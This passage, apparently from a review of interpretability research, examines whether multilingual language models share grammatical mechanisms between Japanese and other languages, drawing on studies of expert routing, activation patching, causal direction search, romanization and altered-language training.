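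In the middle layers, masking the Japanese experts has almost no effect. In the late layers, it lowers output-language consistency by 24 points, whereas masking any other language's experts changes it by less than 7. On a translation test, this consistency falls from 99.6% to 73.7%. The effect of late-layer masking on accuracy is unclear, because the paper gives both 82.8% and 86.0% for Japanese.

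Qwen3 therefore has late experts that help keep its output in Japanese, but it relies on the equivalent experts more for French and German. On the translation test, consistency falls to 13.1% for French and 21.3% for German when these experts are masked. The drops aren't strictly comparable, because the number of masked experts can differ between languages. Some of the experts that support Japanese may also have stayed active because the model uses them for Chinese too.

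### Problems solved in three languages but not in Japanese

A model might fail on a problem in Japanese because it doesn't use the experts that could handle it. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for maths experts in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts per layer. They selected up to eight per layer for each of English, Chinese and Spanish. The average Jaccard overlap between languages was 0.458, or about five shared experts when each language has eight. The overlap between maths and general knowledge questions, both in English, was only 0.054.

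Deng and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in English, Chinese and Spanish but not in Japanese. On these problems, the shared maths experts received 18.4% of the router's weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. They suggest that gaps between languages may come partly from how well the model accesses the shared experts in each language.

The comparison gives routing figures for the three languages in which the model succeeded but not for Japanese, so it doesn't test this reasonable hypothesis. If the model gave the same experts just as much weight when processing Japanese, the failures would need another explanation.

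Their fine-tuning results are more direct evidence. They trained models on maths problems in a target language, with an extra penalty for routing that differed from English. The penalty applied only to the maths experts in the middle layers, on problems that the model had originally solved in English but not in the target language. Japanese accuracy compares as follows:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the routing penalty |
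|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 7.2% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 9.4% | 42.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.7% | 50.0% | 53.1% |

Among the six target languages, Japanese gains the most from the penalty in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and ties with Spanish for the largest gain in OLMoE. One would expect this if Japanese had been underusing shared maths experts. But on general knowledge questions, Japanese gains the least in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 0.4 points.

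Deng and colleagues also tried languages other than English as the pattern for Japanese routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Using Chinese improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 points and using Spanish by 1.2, compared with 3.1 for English. The small difference between Chinese and Spanish suggests that sharing characters with Japanese matters little for these middle-layer experts.

However, results from maths problems may overstate how much languages share. Digits and equations look the same in Japanese and English solutions, so an expert that specialises in them would count as a shared maths expert even if it played no part in interpreting the Japanese sentence that states the problem.

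### Same expert, different computation

A shared expert can process the two languages differently. In the toy layer, expert C receives (3, 1) for *cat* and (−3, 1) for *neko*. One neuron inside C could respond only when the first number is positive, and another only when it is negative. C would then contain an English part and a Japanese part, but the router's choices would look identical. Language-specific neurons in dense models show that a single MLP can be divided this way.

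Different experts can also perform the same computation. Nakamura and colleagues describe upcycling, which builds a mixture-of-experts model by copying one trained MLP into every expert. Before further training, it makes no difference which expert a token goes to. Training usually makes the copies diverge, but routing alone can't show by how much.

The router also does not control attention, which all tokens go through in the same way. The attention heads could use a separate method to link *ga* and *o* to a Japanese verb without affecting which experts the model uses.

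Dense models, including most of the Llama and Gemma models in the earlier experiments, pass every token through the same MLP in each layer, so they have no router to inspect.

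## Whether grammatical mechanisms transfer between languages under intervention

A router's choices show which experts process Japanese text, but one expert can carry out different steps for different languages. To test whether two languages share a computation, researchers find the part of a hidden state that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then change that part in the same way while the model processes the other. If a change that turns *is* into *are* in English also turns *è* into *sono* in Italian, the two languages share at least some of the mechanism.

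Grammatical mechanisms usually transfer between languages in these experiments, but the transfer is weaker when the grammars differ more. Few of the tests include Japanese. Of those, one covers pronouns and another covers word order, but none covers the case particles *ga* and *o*.

### Copying a hidden state between prompts

In activation patching, one prompt, the donor, supplies a hidden state to another, the recipient. At layer ℓ, the experimenter replaces the hidden state of token i in the recipient with that of token j in the donor:

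h_recipient(ℓ, i) ← h_donor(ℓ, j)

The remaining layers then run as usual. If the output takes on a property of the donor prompt, the copied hidden state encoded that property and later layers used it.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They copied the last token's hidden state from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt, one layer at a time. In one example, the donor prompt asks for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the recipient asks for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. When the state is copied at any layer up to 11, the model still answers 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answers *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it answers *libro*, Italian for "book".

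So by layer 12, the last token's hidden state specifies the output language but not the word. A few layers later, attention brings in the word from earlier in the prompt. But Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma 3 4B determines the content before the output language for most languages other than English, and Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual questions that also found the content first.

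The result leaves open whether the concept is independent of language. A model could represent German "book" and French "book" separately and have a translation step for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues took hidden states for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and inserted the average at the word to be translated. The average made the correct Chinese word more probable than hidden states from a single prompt did, whereas an average of five unrelated representations should be hard to use. Averaging over prompts from the same language pair did not produce this improvement. The improvement also appeared in five other models.

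This is good evidence that most of the five languages share a concept, but weaker evidence that any particular one does. Four of the five are Indo-European, so if those four shared a representation and Chinese had its own, the average would still consist mostly of the shared one.

In another experiment, more relevant to Japanese, they averaged a word's hidden states across Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, none of which is Indo-European, and had Llama 2 define the word in French. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when prompted directly in French. But they give no separate score for Japanese, and the words were simple nouns for things one can draw, so the test involved hardly any grammar.

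### Learning a direction that controls agreement

Copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it. Transferring only grammatical number requires knowing where the model represents number, which may not be in particular neurons.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads them over two neurons. When the inputs are 0 and 1, changing the first to 1 should make the output positive, meaning "true". But copying in the first neuron's value from a run with inputs 1 and 1 gives an output of −0.26. Undoing the rotation before copying and restoring it afterwards gives the correct output.

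Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections that each reduce the error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. For a choice between two options, such as singular and plural, a single direction may be enough. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use this one-dimensional version on pairs like these:

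- *The author near the senators* → *is*
- *The authors near the senators* → *are*

The sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The noun nearest the verb, *senators*, is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the verb wrong when the subject is singular.

Let b be the recipient's hidden state at some layer and token, s the donor's at the same place, and a a direction of length 1. The intervention is:

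b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

The intervention changes b's component along a to match that of s, and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. Suppose the hidden state is b = (2, 1) for *author* and s = (3, −6) for *authors*, and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 2 and s·a = −3, so the intervention adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8) to b and gives b′ = (−1, −3). This hidden state has the plural value along a but keeps the value for *author* in the perpendicular direction.

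The direction starts out random. The training procedure keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a to make the donor's verb, here *are*, as probable as possible after the intervention. Arora and colleagues measure success with a log odds-ratio:

score = ln( [p(is) / p(are)] before × [p(are) / p(is)] after )

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to *is* and 3% to *are* before the intervention, and 4% and 40% after it, the score is ln(20 × 10) = 5.3. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect.

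A high score doesn't prove that the model normally uses this direction. Distributed alignment search is powerful enough to find directions that make a model produce arbitrary answers, so Arora and colleagues adjust each method's score for its ability to do this. In the English model Pythia 6.9B, distributed alignment search scored 9.95 and a linear probe's direction scored 3.42 before the adjustment. Afterward, the search scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79.

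Testing the direction in another language is a useful safeguard, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that merely forces the model to output *are* would also make it output *sono*.

### Fifteen languages, with Japanese in one construction

The broadest test of this kind is *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, by Sasha Boguraev and colleagues. They trained directions in each language at every layer and at three positions in the sentence, then tested them in the other languages. The models were mGPT, tiny-aya-base, Llama-3.2-1b and Llama-3.2-3b, all with fewer than four billion parameters. The study covers fifteen languages, but not every language has every construction:

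| Construction | English example | Languages | Japanese included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | *The man/men near the cabinet* → *is/are* | 12 | no |
| Pronoun gender | *James/Mary lied because* → *he/she* | 13 | yes |
| Filler–gap | *I know that/what she saw* → *the*/full stop | 7 | no |

In the filler–gap construction, the sentence can end after *saw* because *what* is already the verb's object, whereas after *that* the verb still needs one.

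Japanese would be difficult to include in the other two tests. Its verbs don't agree with their subjects, and its question words normally stay where an ordinary object would be, so the model has no earlier *what* to track. Korean and Chinese also appear only in the gender test.

The study has two main controls. One replaces the expected words with unrelated ones, so that an intervention on *man/men* would have to produce *dog/give*. The other applies a direction from one construction to a different one, such as a number direction to pronoun gender. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls for every model, construction and position. Transfer for number agreement was similar when *has/have* replaced *is/are*. For the filler–gap construction, transfer to new words was usually not significantly better than the control with unrelated words.

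Transfer also falls with typological distance. Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression for each construction and position, with syntactic distance and model size as predictors. Each additional standard deviation of distance lowers the log odds-ratio by 0.32 to 1.04 (0.32 to 0.50 in the gender test). With natural logarithms, this multiplies the intervention's effect on the odds by 0.73 to 0.35.

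The slopes may overstate how much transfer between different languages falls with distance. Each language tested on itself has a distance of 0 and usually a high score, and the description of the regression doesn't say that these pairs were excluded. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share more tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues write that they have too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't fully explain transfer, because it exceeds the controls even between languages with different scripts.

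The paper reports no transfer values for Japanese alone. Japanese appears separately only as a point on a plot of transfer patterns, where distant languages tend to lie away from the European groups. The regression suggests that transfer to and from English is weaker for Japanese than for French, but it doesn't show how much weaker.

The test sentences also limit what the result means for Japanese. The example, *Haruto-kun ga kita, nazenara kare ga* ("Haruto came, because he"), follows the English order, with the reason last and a separate word for "because" in front of it. Japanese more often puts the reason first, with "because" at the end of that clause, and would usually leave out the pronoun. The suffixes *-kun*, mostly used for boys, and *-chan*, used in the version with a girl, also give the model a stronger clue to gender than a name alone would.

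The choice between "he" and "she" depends on who the sentence is about, not on a rule of Japanese grammar, so transfer in this test could come from the shared semantic space that researchers have found in the middle layers using other methods. The transfer shows that a model doesn't need a separate mechanism for every choice it makes in Japanese, but the test doesn't cover the parts of the grammar that make Japanese distant from English.

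Boguraev and colleagues also conclude that the amount of training text has little influence on transfer. They compared each language's number of web documents with how well it transfers to and from other languages in mGPT. The correlation is 0.23 for number agreement and 0.20 for the filler–gap construction, but 0.72 for pronoun gender, the only construction that includes Japanese. For pronoun gender, the amount of training text predicts transfer nearly as well as a language's average typological closeness to the others (a correlation of 0.85). These correlations are based on 7 to 13 languages, so neither influence can be ruled out.

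### A separate mechanism, or no mechanism at all?

When a language doesn't share an agreement mechanism with others, the model may be processing it through a separate channel, or the language may simply lack subject-verb agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, by Isabella Gidi and colleagues, helps to distinguish these explanations. It compares 29 languages in six models from five families. In the tested forms, the verb changes with its subject in 24 of the languages, only in the third person singular in English, and not at all in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Japanese is not in the study, but it would belong with those four.

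The prompts are explicit grammar exercises, such as "Conjugation of the verb *speak* in present tense: he". The experimenters copy the output of one attention head at a time from a donor prompt with one pronoun into a recipient prompt with another. In Spanish, for example, *meter* ("to put") becomes *meto* after "I" and *metes* after "you", and the two forms differ only in their last token. Let Δ be the model's score for *-es* minus its score for *-o*. The recovery for a head is:

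recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_recipient) / (Δ_donor − Δ_recipient)

If Δ is 4 in the donor prompt, −4 in the recipient and −2 after patching, the head restores a quarter of the contrast. Repeating this for every head produces a map of which heads matter. Gidi and colleagues compare two languages by correlating the two languages' maps within the same model, ignoring the sign of each head's effect.

Among the languages with agreement, the average correlation is 0.59, and it is between 0.50 and 0.69 for each type of contrast. These languages share much of their grammatical mechanisms, but far from all. In a small BLOOM model, the similarity tends to increase during training, much as bilingual features become more common in LLM-jp.

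Swedish has no contrast between verb endings to restore, so for comparisons that include languages like it, the study uses a second measure, the change in the score of the correct verb form, even when that form is the same for both pronouns. The maps for languages with agreement are much more similar to one another than to the maps for Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese.

Distance from English can't explain this, since Swedish and Danish are closely related to English and German. The best evidence is that, in all six models, the English map becomes more like those of the other languages with agreement when the verb needs an *-s*. The language and script stay the same, and only the need for agreement changes.

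The absence of the operation therefore explains the low similarity better than a separate channel does. The four languages without agreement also aren't particularly similar to one another, which is evidence against an alternative mechanism shared by all four.

Part of the difference may also be noise. In Swedish, changing the pronoun doesn't change the correct verb form, so patching may have only a small effect on the score. Maps of small, noisy effects will correlate weakly even if two languages use the same heads. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are so alike that a real mechanism should look similar in all three, and they make up half of the pairs in their group. The shift in English has the same weakness, because the signal is stronger when the verb form changes. If Japanese were added and had a low similarity, that wouldn't by itself show whether it has a separate channel.

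Gidi and colleagues also report that when two languages share an important head, it divides its attention similarly among the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the attention goes to the rest of the prompt in every language. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which they present as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

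### Parts of a circuit that only English needs

Two languages can also share most of a circuit while one uses extra parts. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese on one task that works the same way in both languages and one that doesn't.

The first task uses sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which the model should complete with *Mary*. Earlier research found a circuit for this task in GPT-2, an English model. Some attention heads detect that *Susan* occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. In BLOOM-560M, English and Chinese use mostly the same heads in the same roles. How often each head is active correlates at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English.

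Zhang and colleagues found much the same sequence of steps in two separate models, one trained on English and one on Chinese, so similar algorithms can arise without shared units. In BLOOM, however, both languages use the same attention heads, which is stronger evidence against separate channels.

The second task asks for a past-tense verb, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" followed by *walked*. The Chinese version uses the same verb form both times. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B on 62 verbs and found three kinds of components:

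| Components switched off | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads that copy the verb | Correct verb falls 142 places on average | Correct verb falls 202 places on average |
| Two past-tense heads | Present-tense form rises 83 places on average | Correct verb rises 5 places on average |
| Last few MLPs | Correct verb ranks first in 18% of cases, down from 58% | Correct verb ranks first in 24% of cases, down from about 25% |

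The places are positions in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model needs the heads that copy the verb for both languages, but it needs the past-tense heads and the late MLPs only for English. Without those MLPs, it prefers the past form to the present one only 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The Chinese drop is probably one verb out of 62, though the model was already poor at the Chinese task.

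These extra parts mattered only for English in this test, but they may not be specific to English. The past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了, a particle that often marks a completed action. The Chinese test sentences leave out 了, so the model had no marker to produce. Japanese marks the past tense on the verb, as in *yomu* ("read") and its past form *yonda*. If the heads handle past-tense marking in general, they should matter in Japanese too. The study doesn't test this, though it would be simple to do.

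### Choosing the word order before the language

Unlike agreement, word order comes up in every translation into Japanese. *Separating Syntax from Language* examines whether a model chooses a sentence's word order separately from its language and content. This matters for Japanese because a channel for verb-final sentences could also serve Turkish, in which case it would not be specific to Japanese.

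The experiment uses activation patching on translation prompts that stop just before the informative word. In one example, the recipient prompt asks for "green car" in French, which puts the noun first, so the next word should be *voiture* ("car"). The donor asks for "red chair" in Dutch, which puts the adjective first, so the next word should be *rode* ("red"). The two prompts differ in word order, language and content, and each combination of the three has its own word:

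| Word after patching | Word order from | Language from | Content from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *voiture* ("car") | recipient | recipient | recipient |
| *verte* ("green") | donor | recipient | recipient |
| *groene* ("green") | donor | donor | recipient |
| *rode* ("red") | donor | donor | donor |

The other four combinations also have distinct words, such as *auto* for "car" in Dutch. In Llama 3 8B, patching the early layers leaves *voiture* as the most probable word. This changes to *verte* at layer 14, *groene* at layer 17 and *rode* at layer 19. The model apparently determines that the word is an adjective before it determines that the word is Dutch.

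The dataset that includes Japanese contains 154 sentences such as "the woman closes the window". After the subject, English, Russian and Chinese continue with the verb, while Japanese and Turkish continue with the object. Every donor and recipient pair combines one language from each group. The table gives the largest average rise in probability, with the layer where it occurs in brackets:

| Model | Donor's order only | Donor's order and language | Donor's order, language and content |
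|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |

Word order peaks at an earlier layer than language, and language at an earlier layer than content, in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Llama 3 on these sentences, where order and language peak at the same layer. In the paper's breakdown by direction, the two coincide only when the donor's language puts the verb in the middle. With a Japanese or Turkish donor, order peaks at layer 14 and language at layer 16.

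The count of eight out of nine makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In mGPT, patching hardly ever produces the donor's word order alone. The largest rise is 0.00 for these sentences, 0.00 for modal verbs and 0.02 for adjectives, so the layers where these flat curves peak mean very little. The effects in Aya and Llama 3 are small but more consistent. Even in Aya, though, word order and language appear to switch at the same layer in the French and Dutch example.

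Moving a model into a verb-final language is also harder than moving it out of one. In Llama 3, the donor's order and language together gain 0.04 when the donor is Japanese or Turkish, but 0.19 in the other direction. The corresponding gains in Aya are 0.15 and 0.43. Japanese and Turkish might need extra processing that patching a single layer doesn't supply. But the gains are measured from the next token, so a Japanese word that the tokenizer splits unpredictably would also gain less. The results for Japanese and Turkish aren't reported separately, so we can't tell whether the difference depends on script.

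In Llama 3 and Aya, much of the influence on word order comes from one attention head in the layer where the order switches. The researchers found these heads with the adjective dataset, then replaced a head's output with its average output for another target language. This changed predictions little if that language had the same word order, and otherwise shifted them towards the other order but not towards the other language. The effect is small, and the paper reports comparable results for the dataset with Japanese and Turkish. In mGPT, several heads share this influence, and the strongest one also affects the language of the predictions.

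The same attention head selects word order in several languages, but its outputs for languages with the same order aren't especially similar, so those languages don't share a region of activation space for word order. A study that only measured similarity between activations would have missed the head's shared role.

These experiments test how a model writes Japanese, not how it interprets it. The donor and recipient prompts always share a source language, so no intervention changes how the model processes the source sentence. The sentences are also short and artificial. In a test with 27 less artificial sentences in English, German and French, Llama 3 no longer settled the order at an earlier layer than the language.

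### How much transfer counts as sharing?

Most of these studies find partial transfer, which many different mechanisms could produce. A direction learned in English could capture only a small part of what the model does in Japanese and still outperform a control that has almost no effect.

Suppose a model chooses between two Japanese words by computing x + 3y, where x is its activation along a direction it also uses in English and y is its activation along a direction it uses only in Japanese. If x and y are each 2 higher in the donor than in the recipient, swapping in both values raises the result by 8, while swapping in x alone raises it by 2. The English direction transfers, even though y accounts for three quarters of the full change.

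Researchers can't determine y from a single direction, and distributed alignment search normally requires them to choose the number of directions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number. Researchers could use it to find all the directions that affect a choice in Japanese, then measure how many also work in English.

Comparing an intervention's effect in another language with its effect in the original language helps, but it can underestimate how much the two languages share. In a late layer, a direction learned from English sentences may only raise the score of *are* and lower that of *is*. Such a direction would work very well in English and not at all in Italian, even if the model used the same mechanism in both languages to work out whether the subject is plural. Boguraev and colleagues find that filler–gap interventions have much stronger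 effects within a language than between languages, and some of that difference could come from the output words.

The agreement studies also cover mostly Indo-European languages and test constructions that European languages have. A distant language therefore tends to be included only where its grammar resembles theirs, as Japanese is in the pronoun test. Case marking would allow a more demanding comparison, because German, Turkish and Japanese all mark the object of a verb, but by different means. If a direction that exchanges subject and object in German also exchanged *ga* and *o* in Japanese, that would be much stronger evidence of shared grammar than finding that a direction for exchanging "he" and "she" transfers between languages.

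## Whether script, word order or training data causes the separation

Grammar interventions transfer less well between languages whose grammars differ more. This correlation can't show that grammar is the cause, because Japanese differs from English in script, word order, tokenization and amount of training text. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

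Training experiments show that a different word order, an easily recognised script and texts about different subjects can each make a model keep two languages apart. Script and word order have a much larger effect together than separately. But these experiments use artificial languages or pairs such as English and Chinese, and none includes Japanese.

### Why real languages aren't enough

*When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021) cites an example in which skills that multilingual BERT learned in English transferred well to Bulgarian, which has a different script but the same basic word order, and poorly to Japanese, which differs in both. Word order may be the reason, but Bulgarian, unlike Japanese, is also related to English, puts spaces between words and uses prepositions, and any of these could explain the result.

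Adding more languages to the comparison helps only a little, because languages differ in several ways at once. No natural language differs from Japanese only in script, or from English only in word order, but researchers can create such languages artificially.

Researchers can change the text a trained model reads to see how it reacts to unusual input. To test whether a factor causes the separation to form, they can change the text before training.

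### Japanese in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues changed the input to models that were already trained. They took the same sentences in 11 languages, including Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and converted those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. They then used LAPE, the score that is low when a unit's activity is concentrated in a few languages, to select MLP neurons and sparse features for the native text and again for the romanized text.

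LAPE mostly picked different units for the same language in its native script and in romanized form, which suggests that these units don't represent a language regardless of its script. The Jaccard overlap was typically below 0.3, meaning that two sets of equal size share less than half of their units. The units for romanized text also had close to zero overlap with the English units, even though both use the Latin script. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between scripts peaked at about 0.3 for neurons, around layer 9 of 16, and stayed low in all layers for sparse features.

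The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the division by script is a lasting trait of these models. But the overlap rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two sets being compared are the same size, the share of each set's units that also appear in the other rose from about 20% to 40%, so it's too early to say that a much larger model would show the same division.

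A model might also use different units for romanized text simply because it can't read it. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English, and scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation:

| Language | Llama-3-8B: native | Llama-3-8B: romanized | Gemma-2-9B: native | Gemma-2-9B: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
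| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The argument works for Russian, which the models handle almost as well in Latin letters, but not for Japanese, where romanization lowers the score by about three quarters or more. In the smaller models, the score drops from 0.54 to 0.08 (Llama-3.2-1B) and from 0.65 to 0.11 (Gemma-2-2B). The overlap for Japanese may therefore be low only because the models don't recognise the romanized text as Japanese.

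That text may not have been proper Japanese. Verma and colleagues used ICU, a standard software library for handling text. Unicode, which maintains the underlying conversion rules, recommends basing them on the characters alone, regardless of language. The blogger Sasongko points out that ICU gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings, even in Japanese text. The word 手紙 ("letter") would become *shǒuzhǐ* instead of *tegami*, while the kana around it would come out correctly. Verma and colleagues don't say which of ICU's conversions they used, so this is likely but not certain. Mandarin readings can't be the only problem, because Korean scores just as badly and its alphabet has no such ambiguity.

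### Units chosen for being selective

Even for Russian, low overlap between selected units doesn't mean that the model processes the two scripts separately. LAPE favours units that respond to few languages, and such units can easily detect a script that few languages use.

Suppose 1,000 units respond to Japanese text. Of these, 900 also respond to many other languages, 80 respond to Japanese characters, and 20 respond to Japanese in any script. LAPE selects only the last two groups. When the text is romanized, the 80 character units stop responding and 80 others respond to letter sequences typical of romanized Japanese, such as *tsu*. The sets LAPE selects for the two scripts share 20 of 180 units, an overlap of 0.11, but the full sets of active units share 920 of 1,080, an overlap of 0.85.

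The English results show that the selection of neurons depends on the other languages. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet some neurons counted as English-specific only when the other languages were in their native scripts. A neuron that responds to Latin letters would behave this way, because it would be selective for English while most of the other languages use different scripts, but not once they all use Latin letters.

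*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared all active sparse features, not just the language-specific ones. It tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The features active for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. For paraphrases in the same script, overlap was about 0.54, so changing the script affected the features no more than changing the wording did. From the smallest model to the largest, overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

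The contrast with Verma and colleagues fits the idea that script dominates the selected units but not the model's processing as a whole. However, the models, dictionaries and languages all differ, which weakens the comparison. Serbian is also a favourable case because training data includes plenty of it in both scripts, whereas whole texts in romanized Japanese are rare. Karne used only 30 groups of sentences and didn't intervene on the shared features.

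### What shuffling the words shows

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence and selected the units again. For Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic script, the overlap with the original units was often above 0.7, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 82% of their units. The overlap remained high in the larger models, at about 0.60 in Llama-3-8B. They conclude that these units depend on tokens and script rather than sentence structure.

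Japanese, Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, and the paper doesn't explain how their sentences were split into words. A program that splits text at spaces would treat a Japanese sentence as one word and leave its word order unchanged. The overlap could still fall below 1, because LAPE compares Japanese with other languages whose text did change. A failure to shuffle can't explain the whole pattern, since Korean and Russian use spaces and are stable too, but the Japanese figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the shuffling worked.

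Even if the shuffling did work, Japanese could still have grammar units of its own rather than sharing its grammatical processing with English, because the selection would miss most units that handle grammar. A sparse feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and a feature for relative clauses would fail this test because many sentences don't contain one. A neuron that tracks verb-final order would probably also respond to Korean, Hindi and Turkish, so it would be less selective for Japanese than a neuron that detects kana. The study also covers only MLPs, so it would miss any grammar that attention heads handle.

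The units that pass are largely insensitive to word order because shuffling moves the particle を but doesn't remove it, so a unit that detects を remains active. The result is equally compatible with grammar that Japanese shares with English and with Japanese-only grammar in units that LAPE doesn't select.

### Grammar that becomes readable with depth

Verma and colleagues then tested whether the models contain information about linguistic typology. Each of their probes used the average activation x of a single unit in each language to predict a property y of that language from lang2vec, such as a feature of its word order:

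y = βx + ε

Here β is the slope and ε is the error. The slope was fitted on some languages and tested on the rest. In Llama-3.2-1B's sparse features, language family could be read from the early layers, while sound-related properties could be read mainly from the deepest ones. Units that LAPE selected in both scripts predicted typological properties better than units it selected in only one. Neurons that LAPE still selected after the shuffling predicted these properties no better than neurons it no longer selected.

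So a minority of the selected units do seem to respond to something more general than script, though it may not be grammar. A unit that is active mainly on the languages of India would predict any property common there, such as postpositions or certain consonants. The models receive no audio, so their information about sounds presumably comes from such correlations. Each probe also has only one data point per language, and each unit's score is its best result over many properties, so some good scores will arise by chance. The increase with depth is more reliable than the scores, because the same properties were tested at every layer.

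### Which of these units does the model need?

To test whether the model depends on these units, Verma and colleagues intervened on neurons and measured perplexity in English, Hindi, French and Chinese, but not Japanese. They set the neurons from the shuffling experiment to zero. For English and Hindi, they also replaced the neurons from the romanization experiment with their average values in the other language. The table gives Hindi perplexity as a multiple of its original value:

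| Neurons changed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with and without shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Selected only without shuffling | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Selected only in the native script | 0.31 | 7.74 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on units that keep responding when the surface form of the text changes. The shuffling results for Hindi support this, but the romanization results contradict it. Changing the neurons that respond in both scripts has little effect, while changing those tied to the native script has drastic effects. Even the apparent improvement to 0.31 is a failure, because the model often switched from Hindi to English, which it predicts more easily. The paper's appendix accordingly describes the script-related neurons as the most important.

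Group size could explain both results. Shuffling leaves most units in place, so the surviving group is larger. Romanization replaces most units, so the group tied to the native script is larger. In both experiments, the larger group has the larger effect. The random control neurons match each group in number but aren't language-specific, so they can't rule out group size as the explanation.

The effects also vary by language. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the shuffle-resistant neurons raised Chinese perplexity by 24% but lowered English perplexity by 7%. For Japanese, one can infer only that neurons tied to its script probably matter for producing it, as they do for Hindi.

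### Training on altered languages

Experiments that change the training text can test causes more directly. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character, which gave English an invented script and changed nothing else. They trained small BERT models, each on Fake-English and one other language, then fine-tuned them in Fake-English alone to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on this task in the other language. Using Fake-English instead of English lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points in Spanish, 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in Hindi.

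Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues thoroughly scrambled the training sentences in both languages, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi, where guessing would give 33%. But a scrambled language has no word-order rules, so the models may simply have learned both languages less well. Japanese, by contrast, has a consistent word order that differs from that of English.

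Deshpande and colleagues tested more kinds of change. They paired English, French, Arabic and Hindi with altered versions of themselves, and measured how much accuracy a model loses when its fine-tuning is in the original language rather than the altered one. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the language | Sentence inference | Names of people and places | Parts of speech |
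|---|---|---|---|
| New script | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Word order of another real language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Random word order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Reversed word order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

The most important result for Japanese is that changing script and word order together did much more harm than changing either alone. In English, a new script lowered sentence inference scores by about 2 points and reversed word order by about 3, but the two together lowered them by 19. On parts of speech, adding a new script to reversed order increased the loss by more than 40 points. A likely reason is that shared tokens and similar word positions each help a model match words across languages, so either can partly replace the other. Japanese and English share few tokens and place words in different positions.

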